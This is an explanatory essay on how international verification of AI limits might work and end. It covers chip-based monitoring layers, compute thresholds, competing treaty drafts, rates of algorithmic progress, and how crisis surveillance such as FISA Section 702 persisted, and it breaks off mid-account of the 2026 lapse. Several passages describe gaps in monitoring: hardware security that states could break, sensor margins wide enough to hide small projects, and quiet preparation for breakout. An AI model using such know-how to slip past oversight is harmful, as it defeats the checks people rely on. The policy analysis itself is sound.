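# Can AI verification regimes be built to wind down after use?

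## What would be monitored, and what would have to end?

Under an AI verification regime, states that had agreed to limit advanced artificial intelligence would gather information to check each other's compliance. The regime would consist of the rules, institutions, inspectors, devices and stored data used for this checking. No such regime exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drawn up designs for one, often with nuclear arms control in mind. The designs mostly focus on the specialised computers that advanced AI needs.

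Monitoring of this kind would require extensive access to a large industry and collect some of its most valuable secrets. States might accept that during a dangerous period but want it to stop afterwards. A regime winds down when its legal powers, institutions, equipment and data all come to a planned end. Whether an AI regime could do so depends a good deal on its components, which in turn depend on what it monitors.

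### Why chips and datacenters

Developers train a modern AI model by making an enormous number of small numerical adjustments to it as it processes a large body of data. They do this on AI chips, which carry out the arithmetic in parallel, and house the chips in datacenters, buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, defines AI work as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The most advanced projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. At the paper's price of $30,000 for one Nvidia H100, ten thousand chips cost $300 million, not including the building.

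Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. A verifier could therefore start counting at a small number of factories and follow the chips from there. That advantage may shrink because China is building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought the Chinese industry was probably many years behind, but counting its chips would require China's cooperation, while counting TSMC's would not.

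Baker and colleagues conclude that states can account for computation less intrusively than for electricity, algorithms or data. Electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little physical space that searching for them would be far more invasive. A rule that applies only to thousands of chips or more also gives inspectors no reason to inspect home computers.

The line at which a rule begins to apply is a compute threshold. One way to set it is by the total work in a training run, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real run might achieve 40 percent of that. Five thousand H100s working for ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds) would then perform

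5,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Drafters can also set a threshold for datacenter size, measured in H100-equivalents, so 50,000 chips with half the computing power of an H100 count as 25,000.

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as factories make more chips each year, chips get faster, and better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the newest systems long enough for societies to prepare defences before the capability spreads. If the defences took longer, states could extend this period by also restricting chip manufacture and research that needs large amounts of computation, which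 the paper describes as a costly option. Technical progress therefore sets something like a natural time limit on monitoring, but it also gives states a reason to widen the regime as that limit approaches.

### Six ways of checking

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations would first declare their large clusters of chips and what they had used them for. Inspectors would then check four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rule, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there were no undeclared clusters. A violator needs only one gap, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points alone.

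Security features inside the AI chips would give the fullest view. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a cryptographic certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. Confidential Computing could let an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and learn only the result. Versions of these features are already common, but Baker and colleagues do not expect current ones to withstand a determined state. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies several times, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory. Replacing four million H100s, the paper's example, would cost about $120 billion. Chips could also be designed to work only with a valid licence. That feature would enforce the rule as well as check it, and someone would eventually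 have to unlock the chips.

Inspectors could attach separate devices to the chips rather than rely on the chips themselves. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and trusted computers compare the sample with the declared work. Simple taps could go onto existing equipment, but they would capture only part of the traffic. To capture all of it, engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware next to the chips or in the same package. Inspectors also couldn't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

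Analog sensors measure a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. These readings show how hard the chip is working but only indirectly what it is working on, so inspectors would also re-run random segments of the declared training on trusted machines to see whether they got approximately the same results. They would then estimate how much computation the declared jobs required and look for signs of extra work, such as chips drawing more power than those jobs could explain. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest secret project. Narrowing them might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every datacenter chip. Both sensors and taps still have several unsolved technical problems.

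The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees a confidential way to report violations, perhaps with a reward and regular meetings with inspectors. Inspectors would also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies would gather evidence by their usual means, including human sources and intercepted communications, without needing the other side's consent. All three have precedents and could start with little preparation. They work because large projects have many witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A state that confined a violation to a small, closely watched group might still avoid detection. Baker and colleagues also warned in 2025 that automation could reduce the number of staff on whom these methods depend, and AI has taken over a good deal more engineering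 work since then.

The paper treats satellite images, financial audits and on-site inspections of suspect buildings as useful supplements, because a careful violator could evade them. A regime that states set up in a hurry would probably begin with methods that rely on people, such as interviews, and add hardware as it matured. This order matters for winding down because interviews leave no equipment behind, whereas chips keep their built-in functions for as long as they run.

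### Where things stand in late 2026

After Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

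The next exchange was due by November. Shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting on 19 November instead produced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. In the account of the summit that AsiaOne carried, Bessent did not say whether the dialogue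 had convened or the incident channel had opened. The announced terms do not oblige either country to declare a datacenter or admit an inspector.

Researchers have gone further than their governments, whose official dialogue has barely started. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the United States and China might verify AI commitments. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and it groups verification methods into three complementary types: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.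 The paper commits neither government to anything, but it shows that scholars on both sides can work on the problem together.

The nearest existing practice is American export control. The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely, through datacenters in third countries. The rule is meant to stop customers from circumventing the limits on physical shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in datacenters that supply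 "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas datacenters serving companies from the restricted countries must now identify their end users. Some Senate proposals would also have the Commerce Department track the chips. Treaty inspectors would likewise ask where chips are and who is using them, among other things. But the United States imposes these controls to keep its lead over China, China has agreed to no limit, and no Chinese official gains a right to inspect an American datacenter. Experience with export controls can therefore serve only as an analogy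 for a reciprocal regime.

### Four things that must end

If states built a verification regime, ending it would require ending its legal authority. That authority would come from the treaty, whose existing drafts differ on duration, and from national laws requiring companies to make declarations and admit inspectors. Those laws could outlast the treaty unless legislatures repealed them or gave them expiry dates.

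The inspecting body would also have to close, or at least lose this part of its work. Baker and colleagues leave open whether inspectors should belong to an independent international agency or to national verification offices. The choice affects how the regime would end, because states can dissolve an agency that has only one job, whereas staff in a national ministry or intelligence service would probably move to other duties and keep their skills and contacts.

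The equipment would also have to be removed or disabled, including taps, sensors, cameras, trusted computers for analysis, and any functions inside the chips. Technicians can unplug a power meter, but safely removing a lock inside a chip may require the cooperation of whoever holds the keys.

The data collected may be the hardest part of the regime to end. Full declarations would include models, training code and data, which are an AI company's core property, so Baker and colleagues want inspectors to test this material through systems that release only a little information. Lists of chips, their owners and their locations are less commercially sensitive, but an adversary could use them to choose military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An agency can delete its archive when the regime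 ends, but its inspectors will still remember what they saw, and governments may keep any copies they have made.

An expiry date sets when monitoring stops, but restricting what officials may use it for while it runs takes a separate limit on purpose. Baker and colleagues note that the same infrastructure could test models against almost any rule, and their examples range from a halt on developing a dangerous model to norms about the truthfulness of widely used models. States could install equipment for a ten-year halt, remove it on schedule, and still have spent most of the decade using it for something else. A regime could also keep strictly to its purpose and never shut down.

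A prohibition and its monitoring can also end at different times. States might lift a ban on large training runs but keep requiring declarations, so that each would have warning if another began to race ahead. They would have most reason to do this if breakout time were short, meaning that a party that stopped complying could quickly reach the forbidden capability. Or they might end inspections but keep the ban, and rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to watch for violations.

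American export control is an example of a partial ending. The Export Administration Act, the statute on which the controls rested, expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under a different law, and successive presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. The officials, licence requirements and files remained in place throughout those seventeen years. The analogy is loose because this was one country's domestic law and did not depend on any foreign government's consent. A party to an AI treaty could refuse entry to inspectors once their authority lapsed, but it would find it harder to recover the data they had already taken home.

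## Should the monitoring of advanced AI have an end date?

States that wanted to limit AI for only a few years could write an expiry date into their treaty. The most detailed draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has no expiry date. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that building such a system with current methods could lead to human extinction, and they think the halt might have to last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar limit on training but recommends that the agreement end after five years unless its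 members decide otherwise.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and developers could do smaller ones freely. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Each state would send the coalition's technical body an updated register of these clusters at least every 90 days. People could still use existing AI models, because the chips would keep running under supervision.

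### What "unlimited duration" would mean

The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would hold a review conference every three years. All parties could attend, but only the council could amend the agreement, and only by consensus. If the United States thought the danger had passed and China did not, the restrictions and monitoring would continue. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules.

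A state could withdraw by giving 12 months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control treaties. During those months it would have to hand its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to the council, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender of equipment goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. No coalition could easily force the United States or China to give up chips worth many billions of dollars, so the clause would probably constrain smaller states most.

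Some measures in the draft agreement can end. Monitoring of a chip factory stops once its owner has closed or converted it under supervision. If the technical body's director changes a threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. But a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and a working cluster stays under monitoring for as long as the agreement lasts.

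Scher and colleagues suggest when leaders might lift the restrictions. They would want a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders could add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the explanatory part of the paper, and the articles on review and duration do not mention them, so they would guide the council but not bind it. The council would still have to decide how many years of progress were enough and whose agreement counted as a consensus.

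The last suggested condition for ending the halt, a single cautious project, would also require continued monitoring. Such a project protects the world only if nobody else is running a rival one, and someone has to keep monitoring the chips to know that. Finke, who considers the same condition, assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits, so most of the inspectors could still be needed after leaders declared the halt over.

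### Why the regime would tend to widen

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that, thanks to better algorithms, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins, then after *t* years it takes

C(t) = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP.

The compute required after t years is 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ, which falls to 10²² when t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2. After five years it is 10²⁴ ÷ 243, or about 4×10²¹, so a developer could reproduce what the ban originally covered with a run too small to report.

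The draft allows 16 unmonitored H100s. An H100 performs about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit number format, twice its speed in the 16-bit format that gave the lower figure in the previous section. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this capacity, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips would then complete about 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP a second, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, 10²² in 7.3 days and 4×10²¹ in three days. With the 16-bit format and 40 percent utilisation, the same runs would take about five years, 18 days and a little over seven days.

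To keep the same assurance, the coalition would have to lower its thresholds as fast as the research advanced. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would go from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a datacenter with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, so even their starting limit of 16 would be hard to enforce. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

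For this reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware. It covers more efficient methods of training general-purpose AI, methods that spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track the current jobs of people who used to work in restricted fields, and place auditors in some organisations. If this worked, the compute thresholds could stay where they were. But the coalition would then be watching people as well as machines, and if it stopped, the thresholds would start to fall again. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, later argued in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

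### Is threefold a year the right figure?

The threefold estimate rests on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Most newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each level of capability and includes the later stages of training. The median across capability levels is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. On the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold was too low but thought the analysis overstated the rate.

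*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Its author calls the evidence shoddy because the estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, but bases this on the falling price of running open models rather than the computation used to train them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has the lowest recent figure, with experiments that imply an annual gain of 2.23-fold at a scale of 10²³ FLOP.

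| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the figure | Time until a 10²⁴ FLOP capability needs 10²² | Time to reproduce it on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 5.7 years | 147 days |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 81 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 years | 7 days |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 3 days |
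| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 5 hours |

The last two columns apply each rate to the draft's thresholds, again assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half capacity. At a rate of tenfold or faster, runs of this kind would fall below the reporting threshold before the first review conference met. The technical body could lower the threshold before then, which is presumably why the draft lets its director act immediately.

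All these rates come from years in which developers kept buying more computation, and progress under a cap might be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, this switch reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few such ideas in ever larger training runs, a treaty that froze the size of those runs would also stop some of the progress.

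*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) points the other way. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation was needed to develop each one. Half of them could have been developed even under a cap of eight H100s. Both findings can be true, because Barnett counted innovations while the other study measured how much they contributed, and the half that needed little hardware may have contributed little. The other study's measurements are also uncertain. Its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred thousand times below the scale of its conclusion, and largely left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's author thinks account for much of the gain. A cap on computation would probably slow the fall, but there is no good reason to expect the fall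 to stop.

To leave a margin, Scher and colleagues set the ban a little below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they did not consider dangerous. The calculation shows how quickly research would use up that margin, but it does not mean that catastrophe becomes possible after 4.2 years.

Their draft also assumed, as of August 2025, that using existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. According to Barnett's 2026 paper, once a model can automate AI research, inspectors would have to watch small clusters and check what people were using them for, because training the model may take 10,000 chips or more but running it takes only a few. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, since the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and no state could prove that it had destroyed every copy. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and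 China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a leading AI company has said that the automation of AI development is already under way. A treaty negotiated now might therefore need broader monitoring than the 2025 draft provides.

Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose control by how easily they could recover. He rates better algorithms and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept verification as reversible. This supports leaving out an end date, because states that stopped monitoring too early might never regain control, while states that continued too long could still stop later if they were willing to.

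### The charge of permanent surveillance

Scher and colleagues address the objection that their plan would enable authoritarianism, and concede that governments could abuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. They suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards.

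The comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but people who doubt this would see new powers over researchers and datacenters with little danger to justify them. The comparison also supports starting the regime without addressing whether it would end. Even if a halt prevented a worse concentration of power, governments might keep their new powers after the reason for them had gone.

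The draft's articles provide less protection than the suggested safeguards imply. Multilateral control would initially mean control by two governments, Washington and Beijing. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. Each government's veto would help stop the other from using the coalition against it, but would do much less for a Chinese or American researcher whose own government misused the interviews and employment records, particularly as that government may oversee the interviews. The powers are not tightly defined either, because the technical body can change what counts as restricted research unless a council member objects. On transparency, the technical body may publish details of its tests on AI models if its director thinks this could be necessary to reduce the risk of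 extinction, but the articles on chips and research impose no general duty to tell the public how officials use their powers.

Other provisions offer real protection. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, the technical body's staff can see training data only under supervision, and the coalition can order no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The draft also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum. But it defines whistleblowers as people who report violations of the agreement or other activities that risk human extinction, so an inspector who revealed that a government was using the researcher register against its critics would not clearly qualify.

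Recent American practice is not very reassuring about transparency. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes a "de facto licensing system" for advanced AI models that the Trump administration set up in 2026 and kept secret. Campaigners have sued to make the administration publish the framework. The programme is domestic and has no foreign inspectors, so it is only an analogy, but the same government would be one of the council's two members.

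### The case for a short, renewable term

Finke objects to an open-ended agreement mainly because states might not sign it. Governments' views of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than their views in other areas of policy, so they will want a plausible way out. Under long restrictions, states would also forgo benefits, which Finke takes to include a substantial and sustained rise in economic growth. If members cannot shut down each other's chips, a great power stays in the agreement mostly out of concern for its reputation, so a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

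Another advantage of a date is that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But it is a poor guide to danger, since five years may pass without any progress on alignment. Finke therefore combines a date with conditions. During the five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit on training, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer before agreeing on measures to protect it. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would impose the restrictions at the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

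The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. The MIRI draft keeps the limits in place unless both the United States and China agree to relax them, while Finke's lets them lapse unless the members agree to keep them. A government that had lost interest in AI risk could end Finke's agreement by withholding its consent, but under the MIRI draft it would have to withdraw openly and give up its chips. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide if unanimity seemed too unlikely, but the subset would presumably have to include both leading powers.

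Even under Finke's proposal, monitoring would end at five years only if the negotiations failed. If the members accepted the new conditions, the agreement would enter another phase, and the limit would remain, with no end date, until someone met those conditions.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could cut short. Under their rules, however, both council members would have to agree to end it early.

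Conditions have problems that a date avoids. AI companies would have strong reasons to satisfy them on paper, and anyone who wanted the limits to stay would have reasons to keep the conditions from being met. If the test were a period without serious AI incidents, someone who opposed relaxing the limits could cause one. Finke also describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement that had accepted the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

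Finke finds that researchers have paid little attention to how an AI agreement would end, although most other proposals envisage that it eventually would. One exception is Anthony Aguirre's argument that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI, which implies an agreement with no provision for ending. Finke also examined eight older treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose, and most of their exit clauses deal with a member that wants to leave before then. These treaties are only analogies, and none of them limited a technology that changes as fast as AI.

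AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in an online magazine, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of chip use. It gives no end date and suggests that such inspections might be enough for many years of delay. Because the inspectors would see the research itself, a falling compute threshold would matter less inside those companies, although small hidden projects elsewhere would remain a problem. The commentary also contends that mild intervention now would avoid massive overreach later, which is a reason to act early but does not address when the inspections would end.

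Public debate has not addressed whether the monitoring of advanced AI should have an end date. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Center for American Progress says the letter did not define the mechanisms. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause of any length, arguing that China would not join one.

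### The last-period problem

A known end date affects behaviour before it arrives. States keep agreements partly because cheating today would lose them the other side's future cooperation. Suppose each remaining year of mutual restraint is worth 1 to a state and a head start in AI is worth 2. A state caught cheating with five years left loses more than it gains, but in the last two years it doesn't. If both sides can work this out, each expects the other to defect when two years remain and so has a reason to defect earlier. The agreement can then unravel from the end backwards, which economists call the last-period problem.

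With AI, much of the racing could be legal. Finke points out that developers who were sure the agreement would lapse could prepare before it expired. If the agreement limited only the size of training runs, they could buy chips, hire staff and build datacenters. The fastest construction of a frontier datacenter so far took around four months, and the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt datacenter allows 12 months, so a company could leave most of the building to the final year. Research could continue throughout. If it made training three times more efficient each year, a run on the day after a five-year agreement expired would achieve as much as one 243 times larger on the day the agreement began.

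Such preparation shortens breakout time, which would already be short under the MIRI draft because the chips would still exist. If the operator of the 5,000 H100s in the previous section's example stopped complying, those chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Reaching a dangerous capability would take longer, though nobody can say how much longer. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to catch a violator in time. Keeping the chips therefore requires inspectors. A world that had dismantled both chips and factories could probably manage with fewer inspectors, since new factories are hard to hide.

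One reply to the last-period problem is to make the ending uncertain. Finke's worry applies when developers are confident that the agreement will not be renewed. If renewal were a real possibility, preparing early would be a gamble. But states cannot easily hide their intentions in a public negotiation, and Finke notes that a renewal date gives everyone who wants to influence the decision a date to organise around. Finke's agreement would also raise the limit in steps. Being first would bring a smaller advantage at each step, and members could stop if a step went badly.

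The treaty could also restrict the preparation itself. The MIRI draft would allow the council to cap yearly chip production so that no member could build up a stockpile, and its research rules would hold back the 243-fold gain. Finke warns that extending the limits in this way makes an agreement harder to enforce. A regime with an end date would also then need more monitoring in its final years, when governments might hope to send inspectors home, than at the start.

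Leaving out the date does not remove the problem, because any member can create a last period by announcing that it will withdraw. The MIRI draft addresses this by requiring the departing state to give up its chips during the 12 months' notice, and Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as mutual kill switches, that they chose not to include. Finke recommends no surrender of equipment and only four months' notice. The notice is short so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that began building a large datacenter. But four months would give the remaining members little time to respond if the United States or China left. The harsher terms also have a weakness, because a government that has decided to race would have little reason to announce it a year in advance and hand over its chips when it could stay in the agreement and cheat.

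## Does surveillance adopted in a crisis outlast the crisis?

People who expect the national laws behind an AI treaty to outlast it usually point to history. According to the ratchet hypothesis, a crisis expands the power of the state, and that power shrinks only partway when the crisis ends, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. In 1961, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found this pattern in British public spending. In 1987, the economist Robert Higgs extended the idea to the overall growth of American government.

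The historical cases are only analogies. In most of them, a government watched people within its reach, and no rival state could stop it by refusing to let inspectors in.

### Why power might not shrink back

Surveillance could outlast a crisis for several reasons. A new programme creates staff and contractors whose jobs depend on it, and equipment that is already running often costs little to keep. Ministers also have little to gain from closing a programme, because voters will remember the closure if an attack follows, but hardly anyone will thank them if nothing happens. According to Bradley (2013), a government may also use an emergency opportunistically to increase its power, and the precedent may distort the law in more normal times.

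The best-known critics of the ratchet hypothesis are the American law professors Posner and Vermeule. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they oppose the view that courts should enforce constitutional limits as strictly in an emergency as at any other time. A ratchet would weaken their case, because each relaxation of the limits would have a permanent effect.

Posner and Vermeule question the idea of a ratchet, in which powers adopted in a crisis outlast it. They doubt that the idea is coherent and that any mechanism would produce such a ratchet. If each crisis gave the state ten new powers and it later returned seven, it would hold thirty extra powers after ten crises and three hundred after a hundred. Yet Americans had much stronger legal protection for political speech in 2000 than in 1918, despite several wars in between. Precedents can protect liberty as well as restrict it, and a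 legislature that passed a law in a week can presumably repeal it. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that people grow so used to restrictions that they stop wanting their old freedoms. Even a real ratchet might not be bad if the crisis had exposed a danger that society used to underrate. They also consider the opposite possibility, a "libertarian ratchet" that leaves liberties stronger after each emergency.

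In a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggested that people who support more security at a moderate loss of liberty may simply have reassessed the tradeoff. Vermeule (2008) accepted that executives usually gain authority in emergencies but asked whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

Judges sometimes roll back emergency powers. *Holmes on Emergencies*, a law paper about the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, describes how he wrote both the opinion upholding emergency rent control after the First World War and the later opinion striking it down.

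The critics are right that a power's survival does not prove a ratchet if the danger has survived as well. Terrorism has no agreed end, so people can keep arguing about whether a counter-terrorism law has outlived its purpose. Pandemics and Olympic Games make better test cases because their ends are easier to date.

### Section 702 expired, but collection continued

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone, internet and cloud companies without a separate court order for each target. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A key U.S. government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) recounts that Section 702 grew out of a secret surveillance programme President George W. Bush started after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress wrote key parts of that programme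 into law in 2008.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) was due to expire at the end of 2012. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, setting a new expiry date each time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes. It also used the annual defence bill to extend the law for the last few months before the 2024 renewal. Meanwhile, the programme grew from 89,138 targets in 2013 to an estimated 349,823 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from official statistics quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a roundup from the anoni.net community.

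The renewals also changed the rules, expanding surveillance powers in some ways and restricting them in others. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the 2024 renewal had vastly expanded the range of companies that the government could compel to help with surveillance. The same renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law. Americans' messages to and from foreign targets enter the database, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein warned that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches.

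#### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. That month, Republican rebels defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Congress then extended the deadline by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and the next day both chambers agreed to a second short extension, of about six weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 12 June.

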